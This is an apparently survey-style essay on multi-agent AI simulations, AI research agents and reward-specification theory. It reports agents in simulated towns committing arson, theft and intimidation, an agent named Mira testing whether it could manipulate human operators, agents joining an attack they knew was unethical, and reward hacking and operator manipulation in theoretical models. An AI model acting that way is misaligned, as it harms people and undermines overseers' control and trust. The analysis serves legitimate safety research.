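Like Living Station, the Gemini town was a case of a group building on something untrue. Akkil and colleagues describe the town as a "shared hallucination". Its agents had long philosophical conversations and kept up elaborate stories that had no basis in the state of the town. Some claimed to have rewritten the town's credit records, though they had no tool for doing so.

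The mixed town provides a clearer example because one can trace the error. Agents there proposed creating a new resident named Lux. The Town Hall Administrator, a model that handles proposals, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and the two Claude agents published a letter to Lux saying that a fourth member would make the group more resilient to failure.

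Each agent's prompt includes the list of residents every turn, so the survivors could have seen that Lux was missing. They may have expected Lux to arrive later. Even so, an official record of success had led to a series of further tasks, and each task they finished made the project look more advanced. The same thing happened in the Open Station, where rules about "active" agents grew into a doctrine without the belief behind them being tested.

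Groups without an external score can also do better than this. On the twelfth day, Lovely, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions that related agents' aggression to their scientific output. It cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by the other Claude agent, and made four predictions with probabilities so that readers could score them later. Akkil and colleagues present the analysis as evidence of how the agents organised themselves and don't vouch for its figures, but its predictions can be tested, unlike the claim that the Station is alive.

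### What could explain these outcomes?

The table compares Emergence World with three versions of the Station. Du and Chung gave the agents in the most recent version a research question but no score.

| Experiment | Goal | Check during the run | Models | Length and number of runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored Station | Raise a score chosen by people | A program, plus a model that reviewed papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | About 2 to 7 days; two runs per task, better one reported | New methods and record scores |
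| Open Station | None | None | Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 (Pro and Flash) | 700 ticks; one run described, two more mentioned | Belief in a living Station |
| Station with a question | Answer a question chosen by people | Agents' own experiments, a supervising agent and regular self-assessment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 300 ticks; three runs on each of three questions, one on each of two others | Agents recovered many published findings |
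| Emergence World | Thrive and find fulfilment, plus a role | Energy levels and other agents' votes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini | 15 days; "several" runs per town, one reported | From a stable town to extinction |

The Open Station had neither a goal nor a measure of success, so it can't show which absence mattered more. Du and Chung's agents also had no measure of success, but they had questions to investigate and did useful research. An agent with a question can run an experiment that contradicts its hypothesis even if nobody scores the result. Comparing the two experiments suggests that lacking a question did more damage than lacking a measure of success. However, Du and Chung also used newer models and added a supervising agent that kept the others to their plans, which may also explain the difference.

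All five towns had the same vague goal, so a missing criterion can't explain why they differed. Akkil and colleagues meant to vary only the model, and the difference between zero crimes and 683 is too large to dismiss. It is weaker evidence about the companies' models in general, because the researchers chose fast or small versions of Grok, Gemini and GPT to save money, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the middle model in Anthropic's range. The Grok town ran on a version that doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts, which may have made its agents more impulsive.

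Every town had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the differences between towns either, though they can help explain why there was so much crime. The Gemini town might have been much calmer if the influence level hadn't rewarded punching and no role had called for confrontation, but Akkil and colleagues didn't test this.

Shared memory probably helped the belief in a living Station survive. The Nexus lineage had reached its fourth member, so later agents could inherit the idea from records as well as from colleagues. But the same kinds of records preserved a good idea for more than 1,000 ticks in the scored Stations. A false belief can also last without shared records. On the island, one agent stayed on the ground for 30 hours because of its own private note that climbing wasn't worth trying. A shared archive passes on whatever agents put into it, and the Open Station lacked the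 reviewer and score that helped agents in the scored Stations decide which entries to build on.

### Did the agents copy one another?

Emergence AI argues that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the Claude town. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, the town's Risk Researcher. Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then intimidated Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

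Kade's behaviour depended on its neighbours, as Emergence AI claims. But retaliating against an agent that has burned down your home is different from adopting that agent's norms. If Kade had copied Flora, it would probably have attacked agents that had done it no harm.

The Grok agents changed much more. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraint of the agents around them. That may be part of the explanation, since agents have fewer attacks to avenge in a town with fewer attackers. However, the two groups of Grok agents had different jobs. In the mixed town, Grok controlled the Agent Scientist, the Capability Architect and the Intel Specialist, while Gemini had the Conflict Mediator and the Resource Strategist. A fair comparison would follow the same three roles in both towns and use the same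 version of the model. The paper's list for the mixed town doesn't specify whether it used the version without reasoning.

Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents in the mixed town. The third, Anchor, committed only three, although it used the same model and its role as Conflict Mediator recommended physical confrontations. Its low count could not have been predicted from its model or role. Because two of the ten agents committed 91% of these crimes, another run with the same settings could easily give a very different total.

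Agents can influence one another without copying. The agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that the attack was unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. In the Open Station, agreement and the rule that followed from the belief in a living Station both helped that belief spread. The rule helped because every agent that obeyed it helped lower the others' costs. An agent that doubted the theory would still have benefited from going along with it.

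### Who chose the stories?

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, though they don't say exactly how many, and reported one "representative" run. They say each town's overall character stayed the same across runs while the figures varied. Some of the published figures conflict. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The discrepancies may come from different runs or different ways of counting.

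Some of the most widely quoted findings also seem less surprising given the prompts. Fortune quoted the creators' conclusion that agents "begin exploring the boundaries" of their environments over time. But every agent was told in its prompt that there were many secrets to uncover in Emergence World and beyond, and the World Explorer's role included an instruction to "push boundaries". Emergence AI also highlights an agent called Mira that experimented on the human operators by testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate them. Mira's role as Behavior Analyst was to run social experiments and learn to engineer particular outcomes. Mira extended this to humans on its own, but that was a small step from its assigned role.

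Another of Emergence AI's examples is harder to trace to the instructions. After relations in its town broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This is a single episode, and the company doesn't report how often agents in its other runs did anything similar.

The company uses such episodes to argue that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software that can be proved to block certain actions. In the same report, the company says it makes no causal claims about the models. Akkil and colleagues likewise call their observations illustrations.

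Chung and Du also chose which parts of the Open Station's history to tell. But they have published all the agents' dialogues from that run, so anyone can search them for an agent that doubted the Station was alive. Emergence AI has released its prompts and the logs of the runs it calls representative. Checking whether they are representative would require the logs of the other runs.

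## Can groups of agents do research that has no metric?

The agents in the Open Station had nothing to investigate and came to believe that the Station was alive. Du and Chung later gave six agents a research question but still no score. They took three questions from published papers, withheld the papers, and counted how many of the published findings the agents reached on their own.

### Three questions with known answers

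All three papers were talks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025 or 2026.

- Planning: does a neural network that has learned to solve box-pushing puzzles make plans, although nobody built a planner into it? The original researchers found signals inside the network that represent future moves, and they changed its route by altering those signals.
- Language-model outputs: do they have a simple underlying structure? The original researchers found that a mix of a model's predictions after some texts closely approximates its predictions after another text.
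- Memory: how does a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, keep track of when something happened? The original researchers found that linear networks forget old inputs gradually, while nonlinear ones can drop them abruptly.

The agents received the question and the materials for studying it, such as the trained puzzle-solving network, but had no access to the web. Providing that network helped them, because researchers had already found plans in it and the agents couldn't waste a run studying a network without any. Only the memory question required them to train their own networks.

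### Holding agents to their own proposals

Du and Chung expected that an agent without a score would choose a question because it is easy to investigate, then argue that it is important. Du and Chung added two mechanisms to counter this tendency, known as the streetlight effect.

The first is a Supervisor, a role the GPT-5.5 agent takes on once it has published a paper in the Station's archive. From then on it can't run experiments or publish. Every other agent must send it a research proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about the topic, and promise to stay with that topic for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on each agent by mail, usually every ten ticks. It refuses nearly all requests to change direction, even after failed experiments, unless the work can't continue, for example because an essential software package is missing.

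The Supervisor's instructions forbid it to suggest topics and tell it to approve most initial proposals. It therefore holds agents to the work they promised, which is easy to check, but does little to judge whether the topic deserves 60 ticks.

The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, is mainly responsible for that judgement. Every 50 ticks, each agent has to review its own recent work as an outside human expert, using a prompt the software picks from a fixed set. The agent may have to consider whether it abandons ideas after a few failures or clings to a hopeless one, or whether it writes endless diagnostic tools to appear productive. GPT-5.5 writes every review, whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had noticed that GPT agents assessed research more rigorously.

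These are in-band evaluations. The agents had no metric, but they did have human guidance, because their prompts contain a lot of advice from people about how to do good research.

### A score the agents could not see

Before any run began, Du and Chung divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 items. One item for the planning paper is that the network revises a plan when its route is blocked. Another is that altering the planning signals changes the plan in the intended direction.

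After each run, a separate agent condensed the group's records into a report of about 8,000 words. A GPT-5.5 grader then compared the report with the original paper. An item earned 1 if the report stated essentially the same finding and gave evidence for it, and 0 otherwise. To reduce the effect of chance, Du and Chung had the agent write three reports per run and the grader mark each report three times. The run's score was the average of the nine results.

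An author of the planning paper checked the grader by marking six reports without knowing which system had produced them. The author agreed with the grader's majority verdict on 64 of 66 items. This agreement is strong, but the check covered only one of the three papers. Du and Chung don't name the author, and Chung is one of the paper's five authors.

Du and Chung graded the agents by a metric hidden from them while they worked, so the agents could not write their reports to match the list. This removes the most direct route to reward hacking. But the method works only for questions that someone has already answered, and it gives no credit for an important discovery that the original researchers missed.

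It also gives some credit for using a similar method. Two of the planning items require the agents to find the signals in a particular part of the network using a particular kind of probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activity. Agents that demonstrated planning in another way would lose those points.

### What the agents rediscovered

Du and Chung gave the same questions and materials to Codex Multiagent-v2 and to AI Scientist-v2, which they ran separately with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They ran each system three times per question.

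| Question | Items | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Language-model outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Three runs are few, but the Station's worst run on each question beat every other system's best run, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

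The Station's agents did best on findings that come early in an investigation. On the planning question, they recovered 99.1% of the items about detecting signals for future moves, compared with 60.5% of those about using the signals to change the network's behaviour. They never found that the network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time. On the question about language models, they recovered every item about the existence of a simple structure but only 18.5% of those about using it to predict or generate text.

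The other systems had more trouble moving past the first stage. On the planning question, they often chose unsuitable signals to look for, which hampered all the work that depended on those signals. On language models, they mostly kept describing the structure instead of investigating how it could be used.

The Station recovered 61.2% of the items on average after 100 ticks, and the next 200 ticks added only 1.5 points. For items about nonlinear networks, recovery fell from 25.9% after 100 ticks to 7.4% after 300. The agents' records still contained the earlier work, so the later reports probably left some of it out. The score may therefore understate what the group found, because it measures only what the final report contains.

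### How much did the two mechanisms help?

Du and Chung reran the planning task without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, and recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with an especially large drop for findings about changing the network's behaviour. Without these mechanisms, agents tended to keep looking for new signals and were less likely to build on those they had found. Because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, on one task, the result doesn't show which of them helped or whether they would help on other tasks.

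Even without them, the Station recovered about three times as much as its best rival, so most of its lead on this task must come from something else. Candidates include its mixture of models, its other instructions and its archive of papers. Du and Chung avoid crediting the lack of a central coordinator because the systems differ in too many ways.

Each rival had at least as much time for running experiments as the Station. The comparison didn't match the amount of text the models wrote, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap. After 100 ticks of the planning task, the Station had written about as much as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in its full runs, and had already recovered 72.4% of the items.

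The evidence about how the mechanisms work is weaker. The average research project lasted 67.0 ticks with the mechanisms and 55.5 without, but a rule against changing topic within 60 ticks would probably lengthen projects whether or not the extra time was useful. After 71.7% of 92 reflections, the agent's next experiments deepened or tested its existing line of work. Du and Chung give no comparable figure for periods without a reflection, and the Supervisor discouraged changes of direction throughout.

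One case shows how a reflection could help. An agent had been studying how the network represents walls and corridors, which never move and reveal little about planning. During a reflection, it recognised this weakness and applied the same analysis to the boxes, keeping its earlier work but returning to the original question.

The agents may also have known some of the answers, because the planning paper appeared in April 2025, before the latest of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Du and Chung reply that the rival systems used many of the same models and still recovered little, and that a remembered finding received no credit without experimental evidence. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, though it could have helped agents decide where to look.

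### The streetlight effect and judgement misalignment

The memory question shows the streetlight effect most clearly. Agents often tried to increase how much a network could remember, which they could measure, instead of explaining how it remembers and forgets. They recovered about half of the items on how networks divide limited memory, but few of those on abrupt forgetting. Du and Chung consider the agents' direction scientifically worthwhile, which may be why neither mechanism stopped it. An agent could honestly defend its proposal and keep to it for 60 ticks.

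Du and Chung also describe a more general problem, judgement misalignment, in which agents and human researchers disagree about which results are worth having. They asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 agent-written research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

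This comes from one person's opinion of proposals on one topic, and excluding those that matched the published findings probably removed some of the best. It also lacks a comparison with proposals from human researchers, many of which would presumably be rated poorly too. Still, before starting, every agent had to explain why its topic mattered to human researchers. If a written justification were a reliable test of value, the Supervisor's procedure should have filtered out more of these proposals.

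Better checks on evidence wouldn't solve this problem. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) proposes ClawdLab, a platform where agents form research groups and the head of each group checks claims with external tools instead of relying on agreement among the agents. Such checks might have exposed the belief in a living Station, but a correct calculation about a trivial detail would still pass them.

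### Two questions without a hidden paper

Du and Chung also ran the Station once on each of two questions with no published paper to use as an answer key. One concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats writes number sequences, and a second model trained on them starts to prefer cats too.

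The agents trained the second model with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. A setting called rank controls how much those added weights can express. The agents found that the preference passed on best at intermediate ranks and hardly at all at high ones, but that training only the earlier layers restored the transfer. At rank 128, the second model chose cats 4.4% of the time when they trained all layers and 30.2% when they trained only the first half. Du and Chung repeated the comparison with four other animals, and the effect went in the same direction each time. They believe this result is new.

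Human researchers had independently reported the pattern for rank in a paper released after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents probably didn't memorise it. The finding could still be wrong. Du and Chung cite a later analysis in which the pattern disappeared once the training settings were adjusted for each rank and there was enough data. The agents and the human researchers may have observed the same side effect of their training settings. Agreement with human work was a reasonable way to judge the agents, but it can give them credit for a mistake that the humans also made.

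The other question was why models that process images sometimes describe things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 new examples, it gained only 0.8 percentage points, although another model gained 12.7. This question was less open-ended than the others, because the agents could count correct answers.

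Du and Chung searched the agents' output for promising findings and reported those that were new or matched recent human work. The two cases therefore show that the Station can produce interesting results, but not how many uninteresting or false ones a person would have to read to find them.

### Researchers who rejected both papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also took questions from human researchers' papers, but asked those researchers to review the agents' work as complete papers. The human papers were two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, another leading conference, so the agents could use the web without finding the answers.

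One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of prediction model has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. It could delegate work to subagents, but a lead agent ran each project.

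The original researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

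The agents gave up too easily, based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then concluded that the model's internal signals offered no advantage, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called "a huge leap". Neither agent fundamentally changed course afterwards, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

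Unlike the agents in the Station, these agents received regular verdicts. They knew the conference's review criteria, and a subagent reviewed each draft against them. In about 15 rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A low score is useful in circle packing because the software can try another program within seconds and compare the two. Here each agent had one project that took days, and it couldn't learn from a rejection what a better project would be.

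Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and had collaborated on the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But many of the criticisms are easy to check. For instance, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, although the agents had been told the limit. When the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it saw most of the same failures. That agent did use real data, but it spent its entire budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing its chosen solution.

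### When does adding agents help?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of agents often do worse than single agents. A group therefore might not have helped Kirgis and colleagues, despite the Station's results. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

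On a benchmark of financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One agent could study a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third assessed its operations. On PlanCraft, a benchmark about making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The teams had the same budget as the single agent, so messages between agents left less of it for reasoning about the task.

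Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, because there was less left to gain. Kim and colleagues used their measurements to predict the best arrangement correctly for 87% of the combinations they had held back. The models they tested are at least about a year old, and better models could shift the 45% threshold. The disadvantage of dividing a task whose steps depend on one another should vary less between models.

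Some research can be done in parallel, and some has to be done in sequence. Several agents can look for different signals in a network at the same time, but one of them has to find a signal before any of them can use it to change the network's behaviour. The Station handles this differently from the teams on PlanCraft. Chung and Du designed it so that agents choose their own work, so nobody has to split one investigation into small jobs. An agent can carry a project from the first experiment to the last and read the others' papers when they are useful. The Supervisor's 60-tick rule protects this continuity.

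### Do the findings conflict?

Kim and colleagues studied teams working on scored tasks under a fixed budget, so their results don't contradict the Station's. Their results do show why the Station's can't establish that a group is better than one agent, since Du and Chung never gave a single agent the same instructions, archive and total budget. Using six agents with different models may have helped by trying more directions, but a single agent with six times as many turns might have done as well.

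The results of Kirgis and colleagues conflict less with the Station's than they appear to, because the two groups measured different things. The hidden list used to score the Station's reports gives partial credit, so a report earns points for finding the right signals even if it never uses them. A conference reviewer judges whether the whole paper makes a contribution, and the rejected papers might well have earned some points on such a list. Du and Chung didn't have the Station's reports reviewed as conference papers, and a report that recovered most of the items could still have been rejected.

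The questions also differed. Du and Chung mostly asked agents to explain something that already existed, and often supplied a trained network, whereas both questions in the other evaluation required a new method. Agents in the Station also did worst on the question that left them the most to set up.

The two groups largely agree on the agents' weaknesses. Both found that the agents ran competent experiments and had sensible first ideas, but then showed poor judgement about what to pursue. AI Scientist-v2 with Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers, recovered only 17.2% of the published findings on average, so Du and Chung's results also suggest that ordinary arrangements of current agents do badly at this work.

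They disagree more about how much a better environment can help. Kirgis and colleagues required at least 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged that the agent had done enough, and their agents still settled too early. The Station's Supervisor has almost no discretion to release an agent from its commitment, which could explain why the Station's rule had more effect. The same strictness could do harm when an idea is bad, because the agents in the rejected projects also failed by staying too long with approaches that were not working.

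A direct test would be to run the Station and a single agent with the same total budget on unpublished questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues. The original researchers would then review the reports without knowing which system wrote them.

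## How can success be specified when the outcome cannot be foreseen?

Reviewers can judge a research paper once it is finished, but an agent needs a success criterion before it starts, when nobody knows what it will find or which situations it will meet. Researchers have proposed several ways to write such a criterion, but some goals can't be expressed as an ordinary reward even when the designer knows exactly what she wants.

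### Goals that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. One of its definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return and every other policy earns less.

One of their simplest examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A support agent could face the same problem if a complaint reaches it once by email and once by phone, and the company wants it to refund the customer exactly once. The state records only which channel the agent is using. Let e be the extra reward for a refund by email and p the extra reward for a refund by phone. One refund earns more than none, whichever channel it goes through, only if e and p are both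 positive. But then two refunds earn e + p, which is more than either alone, so no values of e and p make the agent prefer exactly one refund.

The designer can fix this case by adding a record of earlier refunds to the state, if she foresees the problem. A reward could also depend on the agent's whole history, but the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning becomes much harder.

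Some counterexamples matter little in practice, such as one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) where no reward can separate two policies because they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. But when Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting produced some tasks that no reward could express. The share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

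Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, yet no single reward that works in all of them. If a designer doesn't know which environment the agent will work in, there may therefore be no correct reward to find. Their efficient algorithm either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment, and no company has such a description of its customers.

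Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, some combination of rewards characterises that set. In the refund example, one count could require at least one refund and another could allow at most one. This is a theoretical reason to keep limits separate from the goal instead of adding everything into one score.

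### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what she wanted in those situations, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on a map of dirt and grass and writes a reward that penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward leaves out, and may drive straight through it if it follows the reward literally.

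The robot could instead consider many possible true rewards and work out how probable each one is:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible true reward, written as a list of weights for features such as grass, and P(w) is its prior probability. The designer wrote the reward w̃ for the training environment M. φ̃ describes the behaviour that w̃ produces there, such as how many grass cells the robot crosses. w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

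Suppose she could have written either "avoid grass", which leads the robot across no grass, or "seek grass", which leads it across three grass cells. She wrote "avoid grass", and β is 1. If each grass cell is truly worth −1 point, the probability that she would write this is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. If each is truly worth 1 point, the probability is 0.05. Her choice is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because the training map had none. She would have been just as likely to write "avoid grass" whether a lava cell was truly worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

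Suppose the robot must cross either one lava cell or two grass cells. If each grass cell is worth −1 and the three possible values of lava are equally likely, crossing the lava is worth 0 on average and crossing the grass is worth −2, so a robot that maximises its expected reward still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case, which is −10 for the lava and −2 for the grass, so it crosses the grass.

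In small simulated worlds, the method reliably avoided lava when the terrain was easy to identify. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could then label lava as a target.

In one version, two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed later. The robot couldn't know which sensor the designer had meant to reward, so it went to the targets that both recognised. The same ambiguity could arise if a company's support agent solved nearly every problem whose ticket it closed during a pilot. An agent that reasoned like the robot couldn't tell from the pilot whether the company wanted closed tickets or solved problems, so it would look for actions that achieve both.

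Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A more serious problem is that the possibilities the agent considers must already include something close to the true reward, and a designer who can't foresee the outcome can't easily guarantee that. The experiments used simple linear rewards and maps small enough to solve repeatedly, so they are better evidence for the principle than for its use in a language-model agent.

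### Leaving the agent unsure of the goal

An agent could also learn the goal from a person while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. The robot is scored by the human's actual reward, so it has a reason to watch the human and ask questions to find out what that reward is.

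An agent can also have a reason to let a human stop it, as *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues. Suppose the support agent believes there is an 80% chance that a refund is worth 10 points to the company and a 20% chance that the claim is fraudulent and paying it would lose the company 20 points. Paying immediately has an expected value of 4 points. Waiting for a supervisor who approves every good refund and blocks every bad one has an expected value of 8. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can have good reason to preserve its off-switch if it treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence about what she values.

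The agent has less reason to wait if the supervisor makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, which is less than 4 once she is wrong more than a third of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original model's assumptions about human error are typically unrealistic, and works out what the agent would do for any pattern of errors and beliefs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also allows for a person who decides on a noisy impression of her own interests, but assumes that the agent knows how noisy it is.

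Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, often with ten or fewer possible goals. Planning under uncertainty takes a great deal of computation, and the agent needs an accurate model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and only the player knows which one to build. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block that brings the building closer to that design and lose one for each block that takes it further away.

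A standard learning algorithm learned to place almost no blocks because its early ones were usually wrong. AssistanceZero predicts the player's actions and the rewards separately, then uses the predictions to plan ahead. With its help, a simulated player needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and removed the other extra blocks.

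For language-model assistants, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed REVOIR, a method for deciding when to ask a question. The agent lists what the user might want and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if

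V_ask > V_act

V_ask is the expected value of acting after the user answers, minus the burden on the user of reading the question and replying. V_act is the value of acting now, including whatever the agent would learn if the user corrected it.

Suppose a customer writes "please sort out this charge" to an agent, and there is a 60% chance she wants a refund and a 40% chance she wants an explanation. The right response scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. Acting now has an expected score of 0.6 and asking first has 0.9, so the agent should ask. If she can correct a wrong guess, and doing so lowers the score by only 0.2, acting now has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the agent should act. It should still ask before doing anything it can't reverse.

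Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a policy that always asked. More reasoning alone did not have this effect; on a set of ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings. Language models played the users in all these tests, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so its results with real users could differ.

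The main objection to assistance games is that somebody has to know the goal. The Minecraft player has a design in mind, but a company that wants better support may not know what better support would look like, in which case the agent can't find out by asking. The standard theory, like *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), also gives both players the same list of possible goals and their probabilities, so the agent can never infer a goal that isn't on the list. REVOIR partly avoids this by having a language model suggest new possibilities during the conversation.

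An agent can also do harm if its model of the person is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) constructs a case in which the agent's best policy depends on how it thinks people respond to manipulation. If it gives enough weight to one model of the operator, its best policy is to manipulate him and then correct for the resulting distortion in his requests.

### Filling the gaps from outside

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield don't expect any method to produce a complete reward. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, they consider a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows her employer or a court would hold her responsible if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries across the room has no reason to avoid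 the vase.

They conclude that agents need to predict what the people around them would consider wrong and count it against an action. They advise against building one community's norms into the agent, because the right action depends on the circumstances. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the vase is sacred. When the answer remains unclear, people can turn to a third party such as a court. Similarly, a company could have a supervisor decide cases that its support policy doesn't cover.

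Language models have learned a lot about human norms from text, so predicting such judgements is probably easier now than it was in 2018. But an agent can predict a judgement correctly and still not act on it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. The worker avoids the vase partly because she would be penalised for breaking it, and an agent needs something with the same effect on its behaviour. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes a research programme but reports no experiments, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still describes the implications for language models as underexplored.

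A garage that pays mechanics per repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need, because the garage can count repairs more easily than it can check a diagnosis. Economists have shown that it can be better to weaken the reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure, for instance by paying teachers a fixed salary instead of by test scores. Rewarding closed tickets has the same fault, and the company may do better to drop that reward than to refine the count.

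### Turning complaints into criteria

People often find it easier to object to a piece of work than to define good work in advance. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns such objections into criteria. In one case, a web agent had to compare the iPhone 14 Pro with the iPhone 15 Pro but selected the iPhone 16 Pro Max. A person commented that it hadn't used the drop-down menu to choose the right models. A language model linked the comment to that action and marked it as negative. Another model grouped it with similar comments into a criterion about using the correct parts of a web page, with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A model judge can then apply the criterion to new work.

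Zhu and colleagues use two measures to check a set of criteria. Coverage is the share of points in people's feedback that match one of the judge's verdicts. Redundancy is the share of verdicts that match nothing in the feedback. If a person makes two points and the judge reaches four verdicts, only one of which matches a point, coverage is 50% and redundancy is 75%.

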